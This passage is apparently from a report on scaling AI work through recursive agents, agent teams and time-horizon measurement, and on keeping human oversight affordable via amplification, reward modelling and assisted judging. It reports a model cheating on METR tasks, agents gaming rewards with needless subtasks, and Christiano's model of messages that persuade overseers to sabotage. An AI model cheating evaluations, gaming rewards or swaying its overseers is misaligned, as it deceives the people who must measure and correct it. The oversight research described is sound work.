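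People supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. Every prompt told the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. A conventional program of a few lines could follow the same rule perfectly. MAKER shows that unreliable model calls can reliably carry out a known plan, and Cognizant describes it in much the same way, with planning as the next step. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues let the model propose how to split each problem and had other calls vote on the proposals. That version solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

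### Letting the model split its own input

Long inputs cause another kind of failure. A language model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once, and its answers often get worse well before the window is full. Developers usually deal with this by compaction, in which a model summarises the text so far and discards the original. Compaction works badly when the answer depends on details that the summary left out.

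Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the user's whole prompt outside the model, as a variable in a programming session. The model receives only basic facts about the prompt, such as its length and how it begins. It writes code to look at parts of the text, and that code can call further models on any part. The session returns only a short extract of what the code prints, so the model's context window stays mostly empty.

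Suppose someone asks a model how many of 5,000 customer letters complain about late delivery. The model can write a loop that separates the letters, sends each one to a new model call, and counts the yes answers. Many older agent designs also let a model call copies of itself, but the model has to write out every request in words, which is practical for five subtasks but not for 5,000.

The main tests used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the inner calls. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about collections of computer code. The answer to each BrowseComp-Plus question is spread across several documents in a set of 1,000. In OOLONG, the answer depends on nearly every line of the input, and in OOLONG-Pairs it depends on nearly every pair of lines. The scores are percentages.

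| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58 | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct, a coding agent, with inner calls | 24 | 0 | 40 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive Language Model, no inner calls | 58 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| Recursive Language Model, one level of calls | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
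| Recursive Language Model, three levels | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

Taking the median over the four benchmarks, the version with one level of calls scored 26% higher than compaction, 130% higher than CodeAct with inner calls and 13% higher than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These are relative gains, not percentage points. The comparison with Claude Code is less controlled than the others because Claude Code ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.1.

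Much of the benefit doesn't require recursion. On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, an ordinary coding agent that could keep the text in a file did slightly better than the version with one level of recursive calls. GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents, at 6 to 11 million tokens, didn't fit in its context window. Recursive calls clearly helped on the two OOLONG tasks, where the model has to understand almost every line and can't search for a keyword.

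Adding more levels of calls did not always help either. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made more syntax errors, the CodeQA score fell from 66% without inner calls to 44% with three levels, because each inner call could make the same errors. The average cost was similar to that of the other methods, but a few runs were very expensive because the model struggled to find an answer.

### What recursion can do in principle

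In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (ICML 2026), Yang, Srebro and Li asked how much a small context window limits a model that can call itself. In their simplest design, the model can pause its work, start a copy on a subtask with an empty context, and then receive only the copy's answer. The copy can do the same. The paused contexts accumulate in ordinary storage, and the model reads only its current context.

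In the paper's main theorem, n is the length of the input and S(n), which is at least n, is the size of the model's context window. A recursive model can solve any problem that a computer can solve in 2^O(S(n)) time, which is exponential in the window size, while keeping its active context within O(S(n)). A model that writes all its reasoning in one sequence can only solve problems that take time up to roughly the square of the window size, and would need an exponentially larger window to match the recursive model.

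One of the proofs relies on the fact that the contents of each cell in a computer's memory depend on only a few facts about the step before. To find out what a cell contains after a billion steps, a model can call copies of itself to work out those facts for the previous step, and the copies can do the same, back to the start. Each copy's context needs to contain only the original input, a step number and a position. A step number in the billions takes about 30 binary digits, so the context stays small even when the computation is very long.

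This result comes with strong conditions:

- The input has to fit in the window. Recursion by itself doesn't help a model read a document that is too long for it, which is the problem Zhang, Kraska and Khattab solved with code.
- The number of nested calls has no limit, and may have to grow exponentially.
- The total amount of generated text has no limit either. Without a way to save and reuse answers, copies may solve the same subtask many times.
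- The theorem shows that a suitable model exists. Training might not find it, and every step has to be right, so the error rates discussed above would still apply.

A recursive model with a fixed number of levels can solve only problems that need memory proportional to its window, and a model that summarises its own work can already solve those. Yang, Srebro and Li also proved that more elaborate ways of coordinating the calls add no further power under the same limits. Most recursive agents in use have one or two levels, so these results give little reason to expect them to outperform good summarising. They may still do better because real models are often distracted by irrelevant text.

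The experiments tested smaller versions of this. In one, the researchers trained three versions of a 3.18-million-parameter model to reproduce a program's search through positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board, using the same searches for each. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, the recursive version reproduced the whole search 38.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a version that erased and summarised its work and 1% for one that kept everything in a single sequence. A program chose how to split the problem, as in the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, and the model learned to copy it.

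*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, explains the gap on longer searches. With enough training data, a model that saw all earlier work eventually caught up with the recursive model on familiar kinds of problems. Its performance collapsed on longer problems because it had learned shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer in the training examples. The recursive model couldn't copy that value because irrelevant text was hidden from it, so it learned the intended rule, which the other model was equally capable of representing.

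### Training models to delegate

A model trained to work alone may split tasks badly, or not at all. Researchers have therefore begun to use reinforcement learning to train models on whole trees of calls. Deciding what to reward is difficult because the model makes up the subtasks as it goes, so nobody has prepared correct answers for them.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, give every call in the tree its own reward:

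R = own success + λ × (average success of the calls it made)

If λ is 0.4, a call that succeeds while half of its subtasks fail gets a reward of 1.2, and a call that fails while all of its subtasks succeed gets 0.4. A program checks success where possible, and GPT-5-mini judges the other cases. Training compares each reward with the average result of other attempts at the same original task. It also gives every level of the tree equal weight, so that the many small calls at the bottom don't dominate. In two of the three sets of experiments, λ was zero because the model already delegated enough.

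The baseline was the same model, trained to do each task alone. On TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game in which making one item requires making others first, both versions trained only on medium-difficulty tasks. With plenty of room in the context window, the recursive agent solved 88% of the hard tasks, compared with 20% for the single agent. On questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, the recursive agent's average score was 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the single agent. On DeepDive, a set of web research questions, the recursive agent succeeded on 40% and the single agent on 24%, but the test had only 50 questions, so the difference is eight answers.

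The recursive agents also did far more work. On the DeepDive questions that both agents solved, the recursive agent averaged 121 steps and the single agent about five. A fairer test would give the single agent a similar budget, perhaps by letting it try many times and taking a vote among its answers. Working in parallel saved time on the harder crafting tasks, but the recursive agent was much slower on the other two benchmarks. Crafting is also an ideal case for delegation, since every subtask looks like a smaller version of the whole.

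When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful subtasks instead of their average success, the model created many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success on the actual task fell sharply. Developers face the same problem when they reward models for answers, because models can exploit those rewards too.

Even the corrected reward doesn't show whether the subtasks were the right ones to create. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with three training signals, one each for doing a subtask, splitting a task and judging the result.

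Before a call starts a subtask, it writes a short list of weighted criteria for success. If the subtask is to find out when a bridge opened, it might give 0.5 for a date supported by a source, 0.3 for identifying the right bridge and 0.2 for the requested format. The criteria then stay fixed, and another call to the same model scores the finished work against them. That score is the reward for the subtask. Work that fully meets the first two criteria and misses the third gets 0.8, and unfinished work gets zero.

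The reward for splitting depends on how much of the work a subtask covered. If the whole task succeeds and ten calls in the tree made no further calls, a subtask that accounts for six of those ten earns 0.6. If the whole task fails, every split earns zero. The ten calls count equally, however trivial they are, so a model could in principle raise its reward by cutting some of the work into needlessly small pieces.

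A model that writes its own marking criteria could obviously make them easy to meet. Lyu and colleagues therefore train the writing of criteria separately, against an outside check. They run the same subtask several times and have a program or a judge decide which attempts succeeded. The loss for a successful attempt scoring sᵢ and a failed one scoring sⱼ is

max(0, δ − sᵢ + sⱼ)

where δ is the margin by which the better attempt should win. With a margin of 0.2 and scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the loss is 0.1. The criteria earn full reward only when they put successful attempts clearly above failed ones.

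This raised average results by 5.38 points on TextCraft-Synth and 13.14 points on a second benchmark, TextWorld-Sync, compared with strong recursive baselines, mainly the method of Gandhi and colleagues. Using the criteria to choose among several attempts at each subtask added another 2.43 points on TextWorld-Sync. Rewarding subtasks with the model's own trained criteria also worked better than using the judge's verdict directly. These results are encouraging, but both the criteria and the final tasks relied on verifiable outcomes.

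### Learning a split that carries over

Training on long tasks is expensive, so it would help if a model could learn to split short tasks and then apply the same method to long ones. In November 2026, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested this in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. A harness is the software around a model that controls the input to each call and the tools it can use. They suggest that a good harness can turn an unfamiliar task into calls that are each familiar to the model. A model that has learned to label 100 lines by giving them to inner calls in small batches can label 10,000 lines the same way, without any single call having to do anything new.

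Researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, in four setups on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. When the model worked as a Recursive Language Model, its results on the long versions closely tracked its training results. When it read everything directly, it often did better in training but improved much less on the long versions. With a coding harness but no inner calls, it did well on tasks that code alone could solve but struggled when it had to read and understand many lines.

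The benefit was much weaker on eight harder benchmarks that didn't resemble the training tasks. Training on the short tasks raised the average score of the recursive version of Qwen3-30B from 15.3 to 22.3, only about level with the 22.6 that the same model scored by reading directly. The recursive version had learned to delegate less often. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 46.1 to 48.5.

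To teach the split more directly, the researchers next gave Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, separate examples from each benchmark and asked it to find a good way of splitting the task. Claude then built artificial practice tasks that the same split would solve. In some of these, the inner calls were fake and returned prepared answers, so the model being trained could practise delegating with less computation. After training on about 9,500 worked examples, mostly of the top-level call, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 58.5, a relative gain of 26.9% over its starting point. It delegated in 97% of runs, up from 43%, and took about a third as many turns. Its score on BrowseComp-Plus hardly changed.

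The practice tasks were designed with these eight benchmarks in mind, so this isn't quite a test of general skill at splitting tasks. But the model did have to apply the method to benchmark material that differed from the practice tasks.

In another experiment, the model had to solve each of four tasks to see the next. The trained model solved such tasks individually 97.5% of the time, a rate at which it would complete four independent tasks about 90% of the time. In a single run of the harness, it completed all four only 55.2% of the time. When advised to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of itself, it completed all four 47.2% of the time. After training on examples of this delegation, it did so 77.5% of the time.

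### Who chooses the split

The systems differ in who decides how to divide the work:

| System | Who chooses the split | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MAKER, Towers of Hanoi | People | A rule in every prompt |
| MAKER, multiplication | The model | Its own proposals, which other calls vote on |
| Recursive Language Models | The model | General instructions and examples, sometimes with hints |
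| Recursive model for 4 × 4 Go | A program | The model copies the program's searches |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | The model | Rewards for success, its own and sometimes that of its subtasks |
| Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents | The model | Rewards for solving, splitting and judging |
| The trained Qwen3.8-27B | The model | Examples built around splits that a stronger model found |

Letting a model choose how to split a task can lower its score. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems made of subproblems that depend on each other. It solved 38.7% working alone and 50.6% as a Recursive Language Model. Its score on chess problems rose from 36.6% to 93%, but its scores fell from 26% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11% in computer science. When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, GPT-5.2 could do most of the pieces, and its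 overall score reached 65.6%. Its mathematics and computer science scores recovered to slightly above their levels when it worked alone.

Recursive agents differ most from iterated amplification in how they learn to split tasks. In iterated amplification, the model learns from a person's choices about splitting, whereas no person takes part anywhere in the tree of the trained recursive agents. People choose the tasks and what counts as a correct final answer beforehand, and the model can then divide up the work in any way that earns the reward.

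## What do faster and parallel processing add?

Recursive agents usually use far more computation than the single agents they beat, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from splitting the task. The form of the extra computation matters too. A developer can run the same steps faster, run more steps one after another, run many copies at once, or train a fast model to imitate a slow process. These four methods improve different things, though people often describe them all as speeding up AI.

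### Four ways to get more from a model

Running the same steps faster produces the same answer sooner. A model that misreads a table will still misread it on a faster chip. Speed makes long deliberation practical, but it doesn't shorten processes outside the computer, such as the ten years it takes to see how a transit system turns out.

Running more steps in sequence can improve the answer itself, because each step can use what earlier steps found. AlphaGo Zero played far better with search than without it, and a programmer uses each failed fix to work out what to try next. Extra steps take longer, though, and each one is another chance to make a mistake.

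Many copies working at once can do more work in the same time. They can also attempt the same problem separately, so that a vote or a test picks out a good answer. They don't help when each step needs the result of the one before. Ten people could get through a detective novel in a tenth of the time by reading a few chapters each, but the person who read the last chapters wouldn't understand the ending.

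Distillation produces a slow process's answers using less time and compute, usually with some loss of quality. The benefit therefore comes from what people can do with the distilled model, such as running thousands of copies or starting another round of amplification.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Faster chips lead towards speed superintelligence, and parallel copies lead towards collective superintelligence. Neither leads directly to quality superintelligence, since a thousand copies of a model that can't follow a proof may all get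 stuck on the same line. Iterated amplification tries to get there indirectly, by using distillation to turn the work of a slow team into better judgement in a single model. Bostrom thought that any of the three kinds could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

### What human review does to the speed-up

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If human review takes a share h of the original time, and the machine part becomes s times faster, then

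speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, including 5 hours of human review. If the machine part runs 50 times faster, its 95 hours shrink to 1.9, and the whole job takes 6.9 hours. The job is then about 14.5 times faster, and review takes up about 72% of the time instead of 5%. Even if the machine part took no time, review would still take 5 hours, so the whole job can never be more than 20 times faster.

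The speed-up changes which step is most worth shortening. Doubling the machine's speed again would save less than an hour. Halving the review would save two and a half hours and raise the overall gain to about 23 times, which no machine could achieve with the full review in place. Skipping the review would raise it to about 53 times. Halving the review would have saved 2.5% of the total time before the speed-up, and now it would save 36%. Under these conditions, review can shrink without anyone being reckless, because a manager who looks at where the time goes will find that most of it goes to review.

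Parallel copies make the pressure worse. A reviewer with a 40-hour week can review eight of these jobs, which together take one agent about 15 hours. That agent would be idle for most of the week, and a second would add nothing. To keep ten agents busy for the same 40 hours, the reviewer would have to review about 210 jobs, spending about 11 minutes on each instead of five hours.

The limit of 20 applies to a job of fixed size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger jobs. In the original 100 hours, the faster machine could do work that used to take 4,750 hours, with the same 5 hours of review. But each hour of review would then cover 950 hours' worth of work instead of 19. Taking on bigger jobs gets around Amdahl's limit only if review doesn't need to grow with the work, and for many jobs it does.

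Failed attempts lower the gain further. If half of all attempts fail and the reviewer needs the full five hours to discover each failure, an acceptable result takes 13.8 hours on average, and the gain falls to about 7 times. An automatic test that rejected failures before the review would raise the gain to about 11 times.

### Agent teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-controlled evidence on parallel work. It compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations in all. The study kept prompts, tools and total computation the same throughout, so the members of a team had to split the amount of computation that a single agent had.

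In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, agents debate each other. A hybrid team has a lead agent and some discussion among the others. The table gives the single agents' average score and how much better or worse the teams did relative to it.

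| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70% |

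Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. The gains in finance came from work with separable parts. One agent could read regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A centralised team used one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

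Recursive agents did very well at a similar crafting game in experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, but they had been trained to delegate and could use more computation than the single agent.

Coordination also used a lot of the budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, an independent team 11, centralised and decentralised teams 26 to 28, and a hybrid team 44. Every system averaged 4,800 tokens per task, so a single agent had about 670 tokens for each turn and a hybrid team about 110.

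Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This was their most robust statistical result, though WorkBench is a mild exception. If it holds for newer models, which succeed alone at far more of these tasks, the problems where teams help will keep getting harder. The small differences on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are weak evidence because each system attempted only 20 tasks. The poor results of independent teams aren't evidence against voting, since those teams never voted.

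Anthropic reported much larger gains when it let a team of agents use more computation. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and gives parts of it to other agents, which search at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed.

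The team of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. Running three to five agents at once, each using several tools in parallel, also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But the lead agent had to wait for the slowest agent in each group, and Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit because the parts depend on each other too much.

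Even in software development, adding more agents eventually stops being worthwhile. Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in application-building tasks, token use per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total token use kept rising. Token use per agent doesn't measure the quality of the application, so eight agents may not build the best one.

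With the same amount of computation, a single agent is often the better choice. A team of agents is worth using when the parts of the task are independent and the result is valuable enough to justify several times the computation, or when someone needs the result soon.

### How long a task can AI agents finish?

The usual measure of how much an agent can do unaided is its time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit testing organisation METR, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human completion time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

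METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a ten-hour horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, and someone who already knows the code would need less time.

METR does not count a task as long if it splits easily into short ones. For example, it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's time horizon therefore mostly measures sequential work, and whatever parallel copies can do is additional.

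A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Running many copies and keeping any success would therefore solve about two-thirds of these tasks, and further copies would add very little.

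Time horizons grew so quickly in 2026 that METR ran short of tasks long enough to measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second figure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these estimates reliable.

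In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurement with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can handle is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

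The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative assumption, while a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the new set of tasks, most of the human times are estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about as difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

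A bigger problem is that METR's original tasks are well specified and a computer can mark them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

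Figures from inside the AI companies are also much lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. METR's figure at about the same success rate is more than ten times as long. Agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. The gap is even wider at a required success rate of 80%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts those horizons at about 16 and 9 minutes.

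### How much work passes between two checks

If a person checks only finished tasks, the work between checks can range from a few minutes' worth to a working week's worth, depending on the kind of work and how often the person will accept failure. Checking unfinished work too uses up some of the time the agent saved. METR (2026) notes that converting a time horizon into a speed-up requires measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves.

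Speed and parallel copies further increase the amount of work to check. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour task in an eight-hour day. Someone who started four such tasks in the morning would have 160 hours' worth of work to check in the evening, and at a 50% success rate about half of the tasks would have failed.

OpenAI's researchers already work somewhat like this. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them running several agent sessions at once and giving agents well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still decide which results to pursue. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do. At that rate, a researcher who spent one hour of an eight-hour day checking would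 have to check 24 hours of agent work in that hour.

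## How is the human share of the work kept small?

A researcher with one hour to check 24 hours of agent work has to use that hour sparingly. The human time a method needs is the number of judgements people make multiplied by the time each one takes, so developers can try to cut either. Doing so usually reduces accuracy or how much the person understands.

### Predicting what the person would decide

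Iterated amplification saves human time by training a helper model, H′, to split questions the way the person does and then take over that work. The 2018 experiments therefore needed no more than tens of thousands of calls to the program that stood in for a person.

The drawback is that mistakes by H′ go straight into the training data. If H′ departs from what H would do on one decision in a thousand, ten million decisions will contain 10,000 that H would not have made. A person who rechecked 5,000 of the ten million at random would expect to find five. Scattered mistakes matter less than consistent ones, such as always giving too little weight to noise in a transit design.

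A person could check only the cases where the model has low confidence, instead of a random sample. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, let a model decline to answer 30% of school mathematics problems, and its error rate fell from 12.7% to 2.7%. At those rates, a person would have to solve 300 of every 1,000 problems, and about 19 wrong answers would get through instead of 127. This works only if the model has low confidence in the answers it gets wrong. If it confidently mistakes a new kind of case for a familiar one, the person won't see that case.

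### How much should the person see at once?

Making each judgement smaller also saves time. A high-bandwidth overseer reads whatever seems relevant, for 15 minutes to a day, and replies in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only very short messages and passes longer material to other copies without reading it.

High-bandwidth oversight lets people use common sense and knowledge that they can't put into rules, and developers can try it with existing models. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that solving the parts of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

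Christiano prefers low bandwidth for security reasons. In *universality and security amplification*, he defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Extra copies of the overseer protect against random lapses, because the copies are unlikely to lapse together, but not against an argument that persuades every copy. Christiano hopes that very simple questions are too simple to contain such an argument, so a group that splits everything into simple questions would be harder to attack than any of its members.

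For this to work, the parts must be simpler than the whole. Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the chance that a certain random procedure produces Q. Half of the time, the procedure picks a question and then picks one of its subquestions. "When did this happen?" could come up when someone asks whether an event caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. It can be reached from many larger questions, which makes it more probable and therefore simpler. If each question has N subquestions, a subquestion Q′ is simpler than the original as long as the original accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that lead to Q′. With 16 subquestions that is 1/32, so each one has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. Christiano was sure that a better definition existed.

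Christiano felt safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. For comparison, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. A tester who tries one question every 30 seconds can try roughly 200,000 a year, so ten testers would need about 50 years to try 10⁸. Christiano thought testers could find attacks 10 to 1,000 times faster by searching for them deliberately.

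This security makes the group much less capable. If nobody may look at a whole French sentence, the translation will be worse, and after enough splitting the group may not know French at all and have to consult a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and hopes the group could regain such abilities by learning to use outside sources safely. It is an open question whether overseers this restricted could still solve hard problems together. They also contribute less human judgement than the phrase "human oversight" suggests, because they follow explicit procedures that someone has to work out for them.

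### Giving the person assistants

People can also judge large pieces of work with help. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which starts by training an agent, A₁, on tasks that a person can evaluate alone. A₁ then helps the person evaluate a more capable agent, A₂, which in turn helps them evaluate A₃. Recursive reward modelling is a form of iterated amplification in which each agent learns from rewards instead of imitating a team.

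One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person evaluating a 100,000-word novel would need about seven hours to read it at an average speed. AI assistants could summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar, so that the person reads only a few pages. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and the person can train the assistants in the same way as the novel-writing agent.

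Keeping the human share small depends on evaluation being easier than doing the work. The list of things to evaluate must also be complete. If nobody assesses the dialogue, for example, nothing constrains how the agent writes it. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions. They expect the person to do less of the evaluation over time, leaving more details to agents that the person has come to trust. They left open whether the assistants' mistakes would build up.

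### Do people judge better with help?

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested both helping people to judge and calling on them selectively in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Three people answered each question, and the researchers used the most common answer.

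Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78%.

Raters received one of two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

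| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% without, 61.7% with | 36.7% without, 20.6% with |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% without, 64.5% with | 36.2% without, 21.8% with |

Overall accuracy barely changed. People did better where the model was already right, where an overseer adds least, but they corrected far fewer of its mistakes. On detailed unsafe plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

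The subtasks were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but often no part was uncertain. Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on questions about different cultures, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

Shi and colleagues then tried to choose between the human answer and the model's answer automatically, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the rule that did best on the test questions averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Most of these rules also wouldn't have saved much labour, because they used the person's confidence, which required the person to answer first. A rule based only on the model's confidence does save labour, but it leaves the model's confident mistakes uncorrected.

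The results come from crowd workers, and each kind of help used a different model, so they don't show that assistance always has this effect. Shi and colleagues recommend testing assistants that give evidence without a verdict, and asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice.

### Judging the steps as well as the result

Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final result, while process supervision rewards it for individual steps. Process supervision takes more human time but gives the model feedback on where it went wrong.

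Uesato and colleagues found that training on final answers and training on reasoning steps led to similar rates of wrong answers in school mathematics, but different rates of mistakes in the reasoning. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for one that imitated worked solutions written by people. Among problems with a correct final answer, the best model trained directly on final answers made at least one mistake in its steps 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on judgements of each step. These figures are rough because the people marking the steps often disagreed. Training against a reward model that had learned only from final answers also worked surprisingly well, reducing the rate of these mistakes to 5.5%.

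On harder problems, process supervision improved the answers too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model to judge steps and another to judge outcomes, then used each to choose the best of many solutions. The step-based model chose a correct solution to 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9% and the outcome-based model scored 63.8%.

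Training it took 800,000 human labels. At ten seconds each, that is more than a year of full-time work. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that looked convincing but had the wrong final answer. A simulation suggested that this made the labels 2.6 times as useful. Choosing those solutions required an answer key, which people overseeing a transit design wouldn't have.

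Process supervision has since fallen out of favor. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, found that reward models that judge only final answers still dominated. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried rewarding steps early in the development of its reasoning model R1 but abandoned the approach. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the company's reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a model that judges them can be exploited. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step rewards can make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long.

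The theoretical case for step labels is also weaker than it looked. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps. The difference can still be large. For example, if the data needed grew by a factor of the number of steps squared, that factor would be 10,000 for a hundred-step task.

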